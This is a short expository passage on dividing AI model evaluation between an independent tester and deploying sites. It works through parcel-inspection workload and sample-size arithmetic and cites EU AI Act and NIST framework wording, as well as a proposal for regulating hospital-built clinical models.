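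The site that will use the model has the right cameras, lamps and parcels for testing it. Hospitals needed very different alert thresholds for the same sepsis model, which no central test could have set for them. But a full test at every site takes a lot of labour. If opening and checking a parcel takes five minutes, the 2,000 parcels in the second test set take 167 hours, and 50 depots repeating the test would need more than 8,000 hours. Small sites also can't test rare cases. If one parcel in 2,000 leaks, a depot with 500 parcels a day would need 400 days to see 100 leaks. Sites can also be biased, because a manager who has already paid for a model may want it to pass.

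Dividing the work between an independent tester and the sites takes less effort. The tester scores the model once on a large sealed set that includes the rare cases, and the developer provides evidence that none of them were in the training data. Each site then runs a short silent trial. Opening 200 parcels takes about 17 hours and, if accuracy is 90%, gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious local problem. Each site should also be able to reject the model, since its staff and customers bear the consequences of errors.

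Neither Article 9 nor NIST's framework requires such a division. The EU Act defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation", as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* page, but Article 9 does not require the evaluator to be independent of the provider. NIST's framework recommends consulting people outside the development team "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation decides how much outside scrutiny to have.

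The roles are hardest to separate when a hospital builds a model for its own patients, because the developer and the site are the same organisation. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a specific framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed for the article supported the plan. Such a framework would need to specify who keeps the test set.
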